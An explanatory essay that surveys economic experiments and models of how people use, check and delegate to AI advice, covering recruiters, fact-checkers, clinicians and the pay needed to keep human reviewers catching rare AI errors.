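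To test the model, Dell'Acqua needed a hiring task with known right answers, so he built the applications from an OECD survey that had measured adults' mathematical skills. He asked recruiters, who were freelancers with at least a year of experience in the field, to judge only mathematical ability. He paid them their usual rate for an hour, $40.25 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

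Dell'Acqua assigned 45 recruiters to work without AI, 46 to an AI that was right about 75 percent of the time, 45 to one that was right about 85 percent of the time, and 45 to a "perfect" one that gave the true answers. He told them how accurate their AI was. The two imperfect tools were real algorithms from an earlier study in which about 400 software engineers had tried to predict the same skills. Each recruiter judged 44 applications, the first four without AI and the next eight with their group's AI, if it had one. After each of these 12, the recruiter learned whether the decision was correct. The remaining 32 counted towards the results, and recruiters got no feedback on them.

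Dell'Acqua dropped 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, which left 5,184 decisions. He reports that including those recruiters doesn't change the results. The table's figure for each tool is the average of the group without AI plus his estimated effect of that tool.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
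| Accuracy on a 10-point scale | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.06 | 8.72 | 8.23 | 8.12 |

Across all three tools, AI raised the share of correct decisions by an average of 5.9 percentage points, though much of that gain came from the perfect AI. The 75 percent accurate tool also produced a statistically significant improvement over no AI, but the 85 percent accurate tool did not.

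The evidence that recruiters did better with the 75 percent accurate tool than with the 85 percent one is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The gap in correct decisions is one percentage point, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about half the time ($p = 0.52$). The gap approaches significance only on the 10-point scale ($p = 0.06$, or $0.05$ with controls for experience and initial accuracy), which combines the decision with the recruiter's stated confidence, so that a confident correct answer scores higher than a hesitant one. Dell'Acqua had registered both measures in advance. Together they suggest that, surprisingly, the 85 percent tool was no more useful to recruiters than the 75 percent one, but they don't firmly show that it was worse.

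The model gives a similar result. With the prior and checking cost used above, and assuming checks never err, a recruiter would check 60 percent of candidates with a tool that is 75 percent accurate and 32 percent with one that is 85 percent accurate. She would be right 96.0 percent of the time with the first tool and 95.9 percent with the second.

The effect on time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75 percent tool spent about 10 seconds longer on each application than those without AI and about 11 seconds longer than those with the 85 percent tool, and both differences are highly significant. Clicks did not differ significantly between any of the groups, so recruiters with the 75 percent tool apparently opened about as much of each application but took longer over it. They may have been reading more closely or trying to make sense of verdicts they didn't believe.

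Two features of these results fit poorly with the idea that people pay less attention when an AI is good. First, recruiters with the 85 percent tool took about as long as recruiters with no AI, so there is little sign that the tool reduced their effort. The recruiters with the weaker tool worked longer than those with no AI, which is odd because in Dell'Acqua's model no tool can make a recruiter check more than she would without one. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, however, people did look things up less with AI than without. Second, recruiters who accepted every verdict of the 85 percent tool would have been right about 85 percent of the time, some 10 points better than the group that used it. On that measure, the group overrode the tool too often.

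Dell'Acqua argues that following the better tool more often made recruiters less accurate. He compares the groups whose tools were 85 and 75 percent accurate, and attributes the whole difference in recruiters' accuracy to how often they followed the AI. But the tools also differed in how often they were right, which affects recruiters' accuracy directly. The estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, and only on the 10-point scale.

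Experience seems to have mattered, though the evidence is weak. With the 75 percent accurate tool, recruiters who described themselves as experienced in hiring gained 3.1 points in correct decisions, against 0.4 for the rest. With the perfect tool they gained less than the others, 10.9 points against 16.8. The pattern was similar for recruiters who had used AI advice in recruiting before. With the 75 percent tool, they spent 16 extra seconds per application, against 7 for those who hadn't. Dell'Acqua suggests that experts prefer to make up their own minds, which helps when the AI is often wrong but hurts when it is always right. The margins of error are wide, so the differences between experienced and inexperienced recruiters could be due to chance. The recruiters also rated their own experience after the task, so working with a good or bad tool might have influenced their answers.

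### When a tool makes people look harder

In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter either checks an answer fully or doesn't check it at all. In practice, people can also skim, stop early or look only at what matters. Economists describe this with rational-inattention models, in which a person can gather any information she likes, and the effort required is proportional to the uncertainty it removes. In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) apply this idea to a person making yes-or-no decisions with a machine's help, and find that the machine can increase her effort.

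They measure uncertainty by entropy, $H(\mu) = -\mu\ln\mu - (1-\mu)\ln(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the chance that the answer is yes. Entropy is highest at $\mu = 1/2$ and zero when the person is certain. Removing one unit of it costs her $\lambda$, and a correct decision is worth 1. She gathers information only if $\mu$ lies between

$$\frac{1}{e^{1/\lambda}+1} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{e^{1/\lambda}}{e^{1/\lambda}+1}$$

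Outside this range she is already sure enough to decide at once. Inside it she reads until her chance of being right reaches the upper limit. At $\lambda = 0.91$ the limits are one quarter and three quarters.

The machine checks part of the evidence perfectly. If a job has two requirements, for example, it might check one of them. Candidates who fail are certainly unqualified, and those who pass are more likely to be qualified than they were before the check.

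Suppose that one candidate in five is qualified. A recruiter with $\lambda = 0.91$ and no machine rejects everyone without reading any applications and is right 80 percent of the time. If a machine rules out 60 percent of the candidates, all of them unqualified, then half of the remaining 40 percent are qualified. The recruiter now reads the remaining applications and judges three quarters of them correctly, which raises overall accuracy to 90 percent. She puts in more effort because the machine has removed enough unqualified candidates to make reading the rest worthwhile.

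The same kind of machine can also lead her to stop reading applications. Suppose half of the candidates are qualified, so without help she reads every application and is right 75 percent of the time. If the machine rules out 37.5 percent of the candidates, 80 percent of the rest are qualified, so she is confident enough to accept them all without reading their applications. Her effort falls to zero and her accuracy rises to 87.5 percent.

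If a recruiter would read applications with or without the machine, its effect on her effort depends on how hard she finds it to concentrate. Suppose 30 percent of candidates are qualified and the machine rules out 40 percent, leaving a pool in which half are qualified. A recruiter who reads until she is 75 percent accurate spends about 60 percent more effort with the machine than without it. One who finds it easier to concentrate, and reads until she is 90 percent accurate, spends about 23 percent less. Boyacı and colleagues prove that when few enough candidates are qualified, the machine always raises effort for people who find concentrating harder than some threshold and lowers it for everyone else. So the extra work falls on the people who find it hardest to concentrate, perhaps because they are tired or overloaded.

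This could help explain the extra time recruiters spent with the 75 percent tool, but nobody has tested it on them, and that tool could not rule anyone out for certain.

In this model the machine never lowers accuracy, because the recruiter reads until she is sure enough and skips reading only if the machine has already made her at least that sure. In Dell'Acqua's model, by contrast, a check would make the recruiter certain, but she skips it once she is 80 percent sure because a full check takes the same effort however little doubt remains.

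Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, prove that advice never lowers the quality of decisions when there are only two possible states, for any information cost that depends on the uncertainty removed, but that it can when there are three. In their example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients of three kinds. Treatment is worth 3 for the 10 percent severely ill, 1 for the 30 percent mildly ill, and $-3$ for the 60 percent it would harm. Without AI, the doctor orders some tests, and her decisions are worth an average of 0.364 per patient.

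Now an AI identifies the severely ill patients without error. The doctor treats them, which is worth 0.30 per patient overall. A third of the remaining patients are mildly ill, and treating the whole group without testing would do far more harm than good. Testing them is no longer worth its cost to her, because the patients who stood to gain most have already been treated, so she treats nobody else. Her decisions are worth 17.6 percent less than before, but she is better off because she avoids the whole cost of testing.

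Chen and colleagues show that wherever some advice does harm of this kind, making advice steadily more informative can make decisions first worse and then better. The harm occurs only when stakes differ between cases. If every correct classification is worth the same and attention has the entropy cost, advice never lowers quality, however many categories there are. In their second example, which has three high-stakes categories and a routine one, advice draws some of the person's attention towards the routine category, but the loss is only about 0.6 percent.

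### Doing the task, handing it over, or handing it over and checking

The recruiter and the doctor always get the AI's advice. In many jobs, the worker can instead do the task without the AI, and *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) adds this option. A worker who hands the task to the AI can spend effort checking the result, and she redoes the task herself if she finds an error.

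In one paper's illustrative example, the worker is right 75 percent of the time by hand and the AI is right 65 percent of the time. Success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer, who also bears 30 percent of the worker's cost of effort. Handing over the task unchecked lowers the chance of success by 10 points, an expected loss of 1.4 for the worker. So a worker who is bad at checking hands the task over if her cost of effort by hand would be more than 1.4.

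Two such workers with nearly identical costs, 1.39 and 1.41, deliver correct work 75 percent and 65 percent of the time, respectively. Accuracy drops this sharply because a worker's payoff is linear in the share of work she hands over, so she hands over either everything or nothing. The employer loses 2.6 on each task the second worker hands over and gets back about 0.4 through her lower effort.

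Checking, by contrast, starts gradually as the worker's ability to spot the AI's errors, $\alpha$, increases. If doing the task by hand costs a worker 2, she hands it to the AI whatever her $\alpha$. She doesn't check at all if $\alpha$ is below about 0.17. At 0.25, her checking effort is 0.44 out of a maximum of 1. At $\alpha = 1$, it is 0.72, and she catches 59 percent of the AI's errors and gets the task right about 80 percent of the time, more often than she would by hand.

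A small improvement in checking ability can also make a worker less useful to her employer. A worker whose cost parameter for doing the task by hand is 1 does it herself if her checking ability, $\alpha$, is below about 0.35. Just above that level, she hands it to the AI and checks enough to catch about 35 percent of the errors, and her success rate falls from 75 to 74 percent. She gains from the switch above that threshold, but the employer gains only once her checking is good enough to make up for the AI's lower accuracy.

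In this model, a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to find, so only better checkers find checking worthwhile. If the AI's accuracy rises from 65 to 90 percent, the worker whose cost by hand is 2 needs an $\alpha$ of about 0.59, rather than 0.17, before she checks at all. An employer could pay her to check, but the rarer the errors, the larger the bonus per check would have to be. Her not checking hardly matters at 90 percent, because the unchecked AI is far more accurate than she is. Greater accuracy does more harm when it leads workers who still do the task by hand to hand it over to an AI that is less accurate than they are. If the AI improves from 65 to 70 percent, a poor checker whose cost by hand is 1 starts handing the task over, and her success rate falls from 75 to 70 percent. This loss no longer occurs once the AI is as accurate as the worker.

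The switch may be less sudden in a real workplace. Huang and colleagues show that if handing over work becomes more burdensome to the worker the more of it she hands over, she hands over only part of it and the switch becomes gradual. Some workers still hand over more than is good for the employer. Tasks also vary in difficulty, so a worker would probably hand over a growing share of them rather than all of them at once.

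Huang and colleagues use data on one clinician reading 38 chest X-rays to show how an employer could estimate the model's quantities. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 findings in 44.7 percent of cases when working alone and 39.5 percent when using the AI. The AI alone matched them in 36.8 percent. The clinician's average time per case fell from 172.5 seconds without the AI to 116.8 seconds with it. Huang and colleagues estimate an $\alpha$ of 0.11 and conclude that this clinician would do best to read the scans without AI. But the drop in accuracy amounts to two cases out of 38, so it could easily be chance, and they present the exercise as an illustration, not as a test of the model.

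## Whether to weaken the advice, hide it or let the AI decide alone

An employer who fears that an accurate tool makes workers careless can change the tool instead of their pay. She can install a less accurate tool, keep the accurate one but show workers less of its information, or let it decide some cases alone. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues work out when each change raises accuracy and test their answer on 3,501 people who judged whether statements were true.

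### Predicting what happens when advice is hidden

Suppose an AI gives each statement a probability $x$ of being true. The probabilities are calibrated, meaning 70 percent of the statements marked 0.7 are true. A person sees $x$, looks into the statement as much as she likes and then decides whether it is true. $V(x)$ is the share of statements marked $x$ that people classify correctly. $V$ already includes any effects of the AI on their effort, as well as the effects of distrust and poor reasoning, so a designer who knows $V$ doesn't have to measure these separately.

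The method assumes that $x$ is the only feature of the advice that affects accuracy. For example, it assumes that people do equally well whether the AI put every statement in a batch at 0.7, or put half of them at 0.5 and half at 0.9 and showed people only the average.

Hiding information means merging cases with different probabilities and showing people the average. In the experiment, people were right about 73 percent of the time when the AI showed 0.24 and about 79 percent when it showed 0.81, so they would be right about 76 percent of the time on an even mix of such statements. If the designer merged the two groups, people would see 0.525 on every statement, and at that level they were right only about 63 percent of the time.

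Merging can never help if $V$ is convex, which means that for any two probabilities $x_1$ and $x_2$

$$V\!\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}\right) \le \frac{V(x_1)+V(x_2)}{2}$$

A straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below it, so the best policy is to show people the AI's exact probability in every case they decide.

The same condition rules out weakening the tool. A tool with blurrier probabilities has the same effect as a sharp tool whose designer merges some cases. Even if $V$ is not convex, she does better to keep the sharp tool and show less of it, because she can still use the exact probabilities to choose which cases people see at all. (Athey and colleagues' "antagonistic AI" is different, because it motivates the manager by recommending candidates she dislikes, not by knowing less.)

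Lost effort can make $V$ non-convex. One example is the recruiter in Dell'Acqua's model when her checks cost 0.2 and are right 75 percent of the time, and the AI's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. She checks only the 10 percent of candidates whose probabilities are closest to 0.5, and she is right 77 percent of the time overall. Her accuracy drops from 75 to 55 percent at the edge of that range, where she stops checking and follows the AI.

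Now the designer hides every probability between 0.25 and 0.75 and says only that these candidates have an even chance of being qualified. The recruiter checks all of them, and her overall accuracy rises to 81 percent. The designer should still show the extreme probabilities, because the AI is more reliable than a check for those candidates. The change leaves the recruiter worse off, because she now checks five times as many candidates and the burden of the extra effort is twice the value she gets from the extra accuracy.

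Someone who always followed the AI would be right with probability $x$ or $1-x$, whichever is larger. If $V(x)$ is lower than that, people make the AI's answer worse, and the designer should let the AI decide alone. A person who weighed all her information correctly would do at least as well as the AI, because she could always follow it. So automation raises accuracy only if people misuse the advice, though it also saves their time.

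### Fact-checking in two stages

In July 2024, 1,501 Americans recruited online each judged 30 statements drawn at random from about 42,000 based on Wikipedia. About 65 percent of the full set were true. The probabilities came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, which had no internet access, while participants could search Google. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of winning $20 that grew with their accuracy, and they learned the right answer after each statement.

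People who saw the AI's number were right 73.5 percent of the time. The AI alone would have been right 73.3 percent of the time, but it did well on different statements. When the AI showed 0.5, so that following it was no better than tossing a coin, people were right 62 percent of the time. When it showed less than 0.33 or more than 0.69, they did worse than if they had followed it.

People also worked less when the AI was confident, spending about 40 percent less time on a statement marked as certainly true than on one marked 0.5. Even so, the estimated $V$ was close to convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity ($p = 0.96$). The test could have missed small dips in the curve, however.

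Agarwal and colleagues used this curve to predict how accurate people would be under arrangements nobody had yet tried. They tested the predictions in September 2024 on 2,000 new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under each of five arrangements, in random order. The time column averages over all statements, counting zero time for those the AI decided.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
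|---|---|---|---|
| People decide, with no AI information | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |
| People decide, seeing the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
| People decide, seeing one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest, seeing its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without seeing it | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |
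| AI decides everything | n/a | 73.3% | 0 |

In the fourth arrangement, the AI decided every statement whose probability of being true it put below 0.33 or above 0.69. In the fifth, it decided a slightly larger share of the statements, and people learned only that 57 percent of the statements left to them were true.

Showing people the AI's probability raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident added another 2.6 points and cut human time by more than half. Leaving the doubtful cases to people beat full automation by 1.6 points, but showing them the AI's probability on those cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. People and the AI therefore complemented each other almost entirely by handling different statements. On this task, an employer could leave the doubtful cases to people who never see the AI's answer and lose almost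 no accuracy.

The three-level display did as well as the exact probability because the estimated curve consists roughly of three straight pieces, and merging cases along a straight piece does not reduce performance.

As the time column shows, the AI's advice reduced effort by only about a tenth on average. To measure the harm, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how accurate people's own information would be without the AI's probability, both when they had worked with the advice and when they had not. The advice made their own information only 0.1 points less accurate overall, but 2.7 points less accurate on the small share of statements the AI put below 0.25. These estimates assume that time, clicks and reported use of sources capture all the relevant effort, and the researchers did not preregister this analysis. The main result doesn't depend on it, because people who saw the probabilities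 did better than people who didn't, even after any loss of effort.

People without AI information did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also easier for people. This breaks the assumption that only $x$ matters, and it partly explains why the gain from showing the probability was 3.5 points instead of the predicted 6.2. The conclusion in favour of showing it still holds, because merging easy and hard statements would still discard useful information.

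### Why people overrode good advice

The participants put too much weight on what they had found out themselves. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29 percent were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's underuse of the AI's probability would add only 0.1. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, radiologists, by contrast, judged their own information well and gave too little weight to the AI.

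A designer might try to overcome the bias by exaggerating the AI's probabilities, displaying 1 whenever the probability was at least 0.75 and 0 whenever it was at most 0.32. If people responded to the displayed numbers as they had before, accuracy would be 74.7 percent, close to that of automating the confident cases. But people who got feedback would learn that a displayed 1 often means 0.8, and accuracy would then be 73.3 percent. That is slightly below the 73.5 percent predicted for showing the AI's actual probabilities, because exaggerating merges cases that people could have told apart.

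Using a formula to combine people's judgement with the AI's probability also adds little. The best such formula would have been right 75.3 percent of the time, compared with 74.9 percent for automating the cases where the AI is confident.

### Fact-checkers and recruiters

Dell'Acqua's results seem to show the opposite, since recruiters with the less accurate tool did at least as well as those with the better one. If only $x$ matters, a weaker tool can produce better decisions only when $V$ is non-convex. But the difference between the two groups of recruiters could easily be chance, so the two experiments conflict less than their abstracts suggest. Agarwal and colleagues contrast the drop in effort of about a tenth in their experiment with one of nearly 40 percent among the recruiters, but the larger figure compares the better tool with the worse one rather than with no AI.

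Pay doesn't obviously explain the difference. On top of their hourly rate, recruiters could earn a bonus of at most about 63 cents per scored application, close to what the fact-checkers could earn per statement. Neither experiment varied pay, so neither can show how much it mattered.

A more likely explanation is that the two groups differed in how much they knew that the AI did not. Unlike GPT-4o, the fact-checkers could look things up, so their effort brought in new information where the AI was unsure. The recruiters had only an application built from survey data, and probably knew little about a candidate's mathematical skill that a good algorithm would miss.

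Full disclosure can also lead to worse decisions when the person knows nothing beyond what the AI knows. Agarwal and colleagues describe a 2025 study of such a setting by Bnaya Dreyfuss and Ruru Hoong, in which people made better decisions with a plain yes-or-no recommendation than with the exact probability. The person does best there by following the AI, and a probability of 0.6 gives her more room to disagree than a plain "yes". Letting the AI decide alone would lead to even better decisions. Hiding information therefore makes most sense in the fairly few jobs where a person has to make the decision and either would follow a simple recommendation more closely than a detailed one or would check much less if she saw the full information.

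### The same task with a stronger AI

Once a designer knows $V$, she can estimate a new model's effect from its probabilities alone, without running another experiment. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, on a random sample of 5,000 statements.

| Model | AI decides everything | People decide everything, seeing its probability | Best mix | Share left to people in the best mix |
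|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no web access | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web access | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With the newer model and web access, the best mix still leaves about one statement in seven to people, but the gain over full automation falls from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. On most of the statements left to them, people would barely beat the AI. If each takes about 45 seconds, as in the experiment, people would spend about an hour and three quarters per thousand statements to get four more right.

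Even the 0.4 may be too high, because $V$ comes from people who could search the web while the AI could not. If the AI has already searched and is still unsure, a person who runs the same search will probably add less than the fact-checkers did in 2024. The AI's own score is probably too low, because Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of the cases in which Sol disagreed with the database and found that 12 had wrong or ambiguous labels and 8 were real errors.

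A stronger AI also increases the accuracy lost by keeping a person in charge of every case. If people made every decision after seeing Sol's probability, they would be right 83.0 percent of the time, 3.4 percentage points below the AI alone. Some organisations may accept that loss because they want a person responsible for the decision. Hiding the AI's probability to keep that person alert would be far worse, since people without AI information were right only 68.9 percent of the time.

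### When workers misjudge the tool

The fact-checkers saw a calibrated probability for every statement and learned the right answer each time, so they were unlikely to badly misjudge how good the AI was. Most workers have to guess how good their AI is. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model a worker who guesses wrong and find that a better AI can then reduce her output.

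In their model, a worker divides a fixed number of hours between projects. Each project takes $t_0$ hours to set up. The AI then attempts it and succeeds with probability $1-e^{-\alpha s}$, where $s$ is the size of the AI system and $\alpha$ measures how much size helps on this kind of work. The worker can't tell whether the AI succeeded, so she spends $t$ hours reviewing every project, which fixes a failed one with probability $1-e^{-t}$. She chooses $t$ to complete as many successful projects as she can:

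$$\max_{t \ge 0}\ \left(1-e^{-\alpha s-t}\right)\frac{C}{t+t_0}$$

Here $C$ is her total hours. More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. If she reviews at all, the best review time per project, $t$, satisfies $t+t_0+1=e^{\alpha s+t}$. If she knows $\alpha$, a larger AI always leads her to review less, take on more projects and complete more of them successfully.

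Now suppose she overestimates $\alpha$. The next table gives an example with 100 hours of work and one hour of set-up per project. The worker who overestimates the AI believes $\alpha$ is about 2.4 times its true value, and the last column adds a worker who assumes the AI is useless.

| AI's true success rate | Rate the overestimating worker believes | Successes, correct belief | Successes, overestimating | Successes, assuming the AI is useless |
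|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 13% | 29% | 34.1 | 32.9 | 33.8 |
| 25% | 50% | 36.9 | 25.0 | 35.5 |
| 40% | 71% | 42.8 | 40.0 | 37.7 |
| 50% | 81% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 39.2 |

When the AI succeeds a quarter of the time, the overestimating worker thinks it succeeds half the time and stops reviewing its work. She attempts 100 projects and completes 25. Without the AI, she would attempt only about 47 but get 68 percent of them right, completing 31.8.

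Qi and Wang prove that output can fall like this as the AI improves whenever the worker overestimates it by a large enough factor. If she underestimates it, output always rises as the AI improves, but more slowly than it could. They conclude that overestimation is the riskier mistake. In the example, this holds only when the AI is fairly weak. Once the AI succeeds 40 percent of the time, the worker who trusts it too much completes more projects than the one who ignores it. At 50 percent, her mistake doesn't reduce output at all, because a worker with correct beliefs would also stop reviewing.

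That threshold is low because workers in this model lose only the time they spend on a failed project, whereas a lawyer who files a brief with invented citations loses more than time. If failures carried a further penalty, workers with correct beliefs would keep reviewing until the AI was much more reliable, and overestimating the AI would do harm over a wider range of reliability.

The employer in the model also pays for the AI on every project, a cost the worker ignores. He therefore wants fewer projects and more review on each than she chooses, even if her beliefs about the AI are correct. Correcting her overestimation of the AI always raises his profit, but correcting mild distrust can lower it, because that distrust pushes her toward what he wants. He can also charge her part of the AI's cost, which makes her more careful with each project, but she stops using the tool if the charge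 is too high.

Qi and Wang have no data of their own on how workers' beliefs respond to better models. They argue that wrong beliefs last because the same AI does well on some tasks and badly on others, new versions arrive every few months, and people often find out whether the AI was right only when they follow it. The fact-checking experiment removed most of these obstacles, which may be why its participants misjudged themselves much more than the AI. An employer could copy part of that design by showing how confident the tool is in each case, so that workers can review the doubtful outputs more closely than the rest.

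In *Augmenting the Operations Manager with a Prediction Machine* (2025), T. Lu and B. Tomlin model managers who forecast how much customers will buy. According to Qi and Wang, they show that a prediction machine can lead managers to put less effort into their own forecasts, so a company has to weigh the value of sharing the prediction against the manager's weaker incentive to forecast. The loss would matter most if the manager could learn things missing from the machine's data, such as a local festival or a competitor's closure. As with the fact-checkers, whether the company should hide the prediction depends on how much the manager's effort falls and how much she would have found out.

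McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, report that managers react more strongly to errors in AI forecasts than to errors in conventional statistical forecasts that perform equally well, though performance still influences their decisions most. If the label on a forecast changes how people respond to it, a designer can't safely assume that a $V$ measured with one kind of tool holds for another, even when both show the same probability.

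## Paying people to catch rare AI errors

An employer can pay a worker to look for an AI tool's mistakes, but the rarer the mistakes, the more the employer has to pay to keep her checking. If a tool is right 99 percent of the time, a worker who checks every answer and a worker who checks none hand in nearly identical work, so paying for good results rewards both almost equally. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025).

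### The contracting paradox

Suppose the AI's answer is wrong with probability $p$. A worker who puts in checking effort $e$, between 0 and 1, catches a wrong answer with probability $e$ and otherwise hands in what the AI gave her. The effort costs her $e^2/2$. The employer pays $R$ for each correct answer. Her payoff per task is

$$R(1-p+pe) - \frac{e^2}{2}$$

If the AI errs with probability $p$ and the worker earns $R$ for each error she catches, one more unit of effort raises her expected pay by $Rp$ and her burden by $e$, so she chooses $e = Rp$. To get her to catch half of the errors, the employer has to set $R$ at 5 when the AI errs one time in ten and at 50 when it errs one time in a hundred. The burden of her effort is 0.125 per task in both cases.

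At an error rate of 1 percent, the employer pays an average of 49.75 per task, of which 49.50 is for answers the AI got right and 0.25 is for errors the worker caught. Most of the pay is rent, which the employer can't recover through fines because pay cannot go below zero.

Whether the employer should pay it depends on how much an error costs. The next table shows the amount of checking that minimizes the total of pay and losses if each wrong answer costs the employer 200.

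| AI's error rate | Effort the employer pays for | Average pay per task | Average loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 7% | 0.36 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 13.9 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

An employer who switched from a tool that errs 20 percent of the time to one that errs 5 percent of the time would be worse off by 5 per task. A tool that errs 1 percent of the time is better for the employer than either, even though nobody checks its work. In this example, the paradox hurts employers whose tools are good but not excellent. If the employer could see the worker's effort, it could pay 0.5 per task and get perfect checking at every error rate in the table.

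The example makes bad tools look somewhat better than they are, because it assumes that a worker who catches an error also fixes it with no extra effort. With a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time, the fixing would take real work.

A small amount of checking effort $e$ costs the employer about $e(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the tool's error rate, and prevents losses of $Lpe$, where $L$ is the cost of an error. Paying for any checking is therefore worthwhile only if $L$ is greater than $(1-p)/p^2$. That threshold is 90 at an error rate of 10 percent and 9,900 at 1 percent, so it rises roughly a hundredfold each time the error rate falls tenfold.

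According to Wharton's research summary for managers, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, rational employers may respond by delaying advanced tools, relying on the AI alone and accepting some failures, or choosing a less reliable tool that keeps people engaged. Qi and Wang mention a similar conclusion from a 2025 model by Guan and colleagues, in which the most accurate machine may not give the best overall results because of how people respond to it.

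Bastani and Cachon also recommend tools that fail in predictable places. Suppose a tool errs on 1 percent of all tasks, but only within a recognisable tenth of them, where its error rate is 10 percent. The employer can then let the AI do the other tasks alone, as in the fact-checking experiment, and pay the worker 5 per correct answer on the doubtful tenth. The worker catches half of all errors, and the average pay is 0.48 per task instead of 49.75.

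### Why other ways of paying for accuracy don't fix it

The formula $e = Rp$ comes from one simple pay rule, and another rule might do better. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove two limits on the possible improvement. The limits hold when the chance of catching an error is any function $q(e)$ with diminishing returns and effort becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it.

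Their first theorem covers pay that is linear in the number of correct answers and a risk-neutral worker, meaning one who cares only about average pay. To keep her effort above some minimum, the average pay per task, $\mathbb{E}[W]$, must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[W] \ge \frac{C}{p}$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the minimum effort. The second theorem covers any rule that depends only on which answers are correct and never pays less for getting more of them right. It also allows for workers who value each extra unit of money less than the last, by using a function $\mu$ that converts money into its value to the worker. The bound is then

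$$\mathbb{E}[W] \ge \mu^{-1}\!\left(C\log\frac{1}{p}\right)$$

For a risk-neutral worker, the general bound grows slowly as AI errors become rarer. Compared with its value at a 10 percent error rate, it is twice as large at 1 percent and three times as large at 0.1 percent, whereas the linear bound grows tenfold at each step. If the worker values money at its square root, the general bound is four times as large at 1 percent and nine times as large at 0.1 percent. In both cases, the general bound still grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

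The proof calculates how steeply pay must rise with accuracy. Extra effort improves accuracy only in the share $p$ of tasks that the AI gets wrong, so the reward for a small gain in accuracy must be at least proportional to $1/p$. At a given level of effort, $p$ is proportional to $1-x$, where $x$ is accuracy, so the slope of the reward must increase without limit as $x$ approaches 1. Integrating this slope over $x$ gives the logarithm.

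The same theorems cover spot checks. If the employer checks one answer in ten and pays only for the correct ones among those, the worker's return to effort falls to a tenth. To restore it at an error rate of 1 percent, the payment for a correct answer would have to rise from 50 to 500, and the average pay would again be 49.75. Spot checks save the employer inspection costs but don't reduce average pay, because 99 of every 100 checked answers were right before the worker looked at them.

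Paying two workers when their answers agree doesn't help either. Yin and colleagues treat the second worker's answer as one more random check on whether the first worker's answer is right. Paying for agreement can work even worse if both workers see the same AI answer. Suppose the second worker catches a share $e'$ of the AI's errors. When the AI is wrong, a first worker who corrects the error agrees with the second with probability $e'$, and one who copies the AI agrees with probability $1-e'$. Checking therefore raises the first worker's pay only if the second catches more than half of the errors. If the second catches none, the first worker's best response is to copy the AI as well.

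The general theorem is limited because its proof requires a single pay rule that keeps the worker checking at every possible error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can design a rule for it. Suppose the AI errs 1 percent of the time and the employer pays about 82 for a batch of 100 answers if all are correct, and nothing otherwise. A worker who copies the AI gets a perfect batch only 37 percent of the time. She does best with an effort of 0.5, which raises that to 61 percent, and the employer pays about 0.50 per task on average. But the employer has to find out whether all 100 answers are right. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the batch would have to grow to about 1,000 answers to keep the pay this low.

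The theorems also leave out payment rules that depend on whether the AI was wrong. An employer could pay a bounty for each error the worker corrects, as software companies pay outsiders who report security flaws. At an error rate of 1 percent, a bounty of 50 leads to the same effort, 0.5, as paying 50 for every correct answer. But the worker earns the bounty on only one task in 200, so it costs the employer an average of 0.25 per task, and the employer needs to verify only the answers the worker changed.

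A bounty works less well if the worker dislikes gambling on rare prizes. If she values a bounty at its square root, it has to be 2,500 at an error rate of 1 percent, and the average payout is 12.50 per task. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the average payout rises to 125.

### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer control how often the prize is available. On a random share $\rho$ of tasks, the employer makes the tool show a wrong answer and pays a bonus $b$ if the worker corrects it. Ordinary tasks carry only flat pay. The worker can't tell which tasks have planted errors, so she chooses one level of effort for all of them. Her payoff from effort is

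$$\rho b e - \frac{e^2}{2}$$

and she chooses $e = \rho b$. The AI's own error rate doesn't appear in the formula. With errors planted in 5 percent of tasks and a bonus of 10, her effort is 0.5 and the average bonus is 0.25 per task, whether the AI errs one time in ten or one time in a million. She also catches half of the AI's real errors, because she can't separate them from the planted ones. For general costs and catch rates, Yin and colleagues give the condition as $\rho\,\mu(b)\,q'(e) = c'(e)$.

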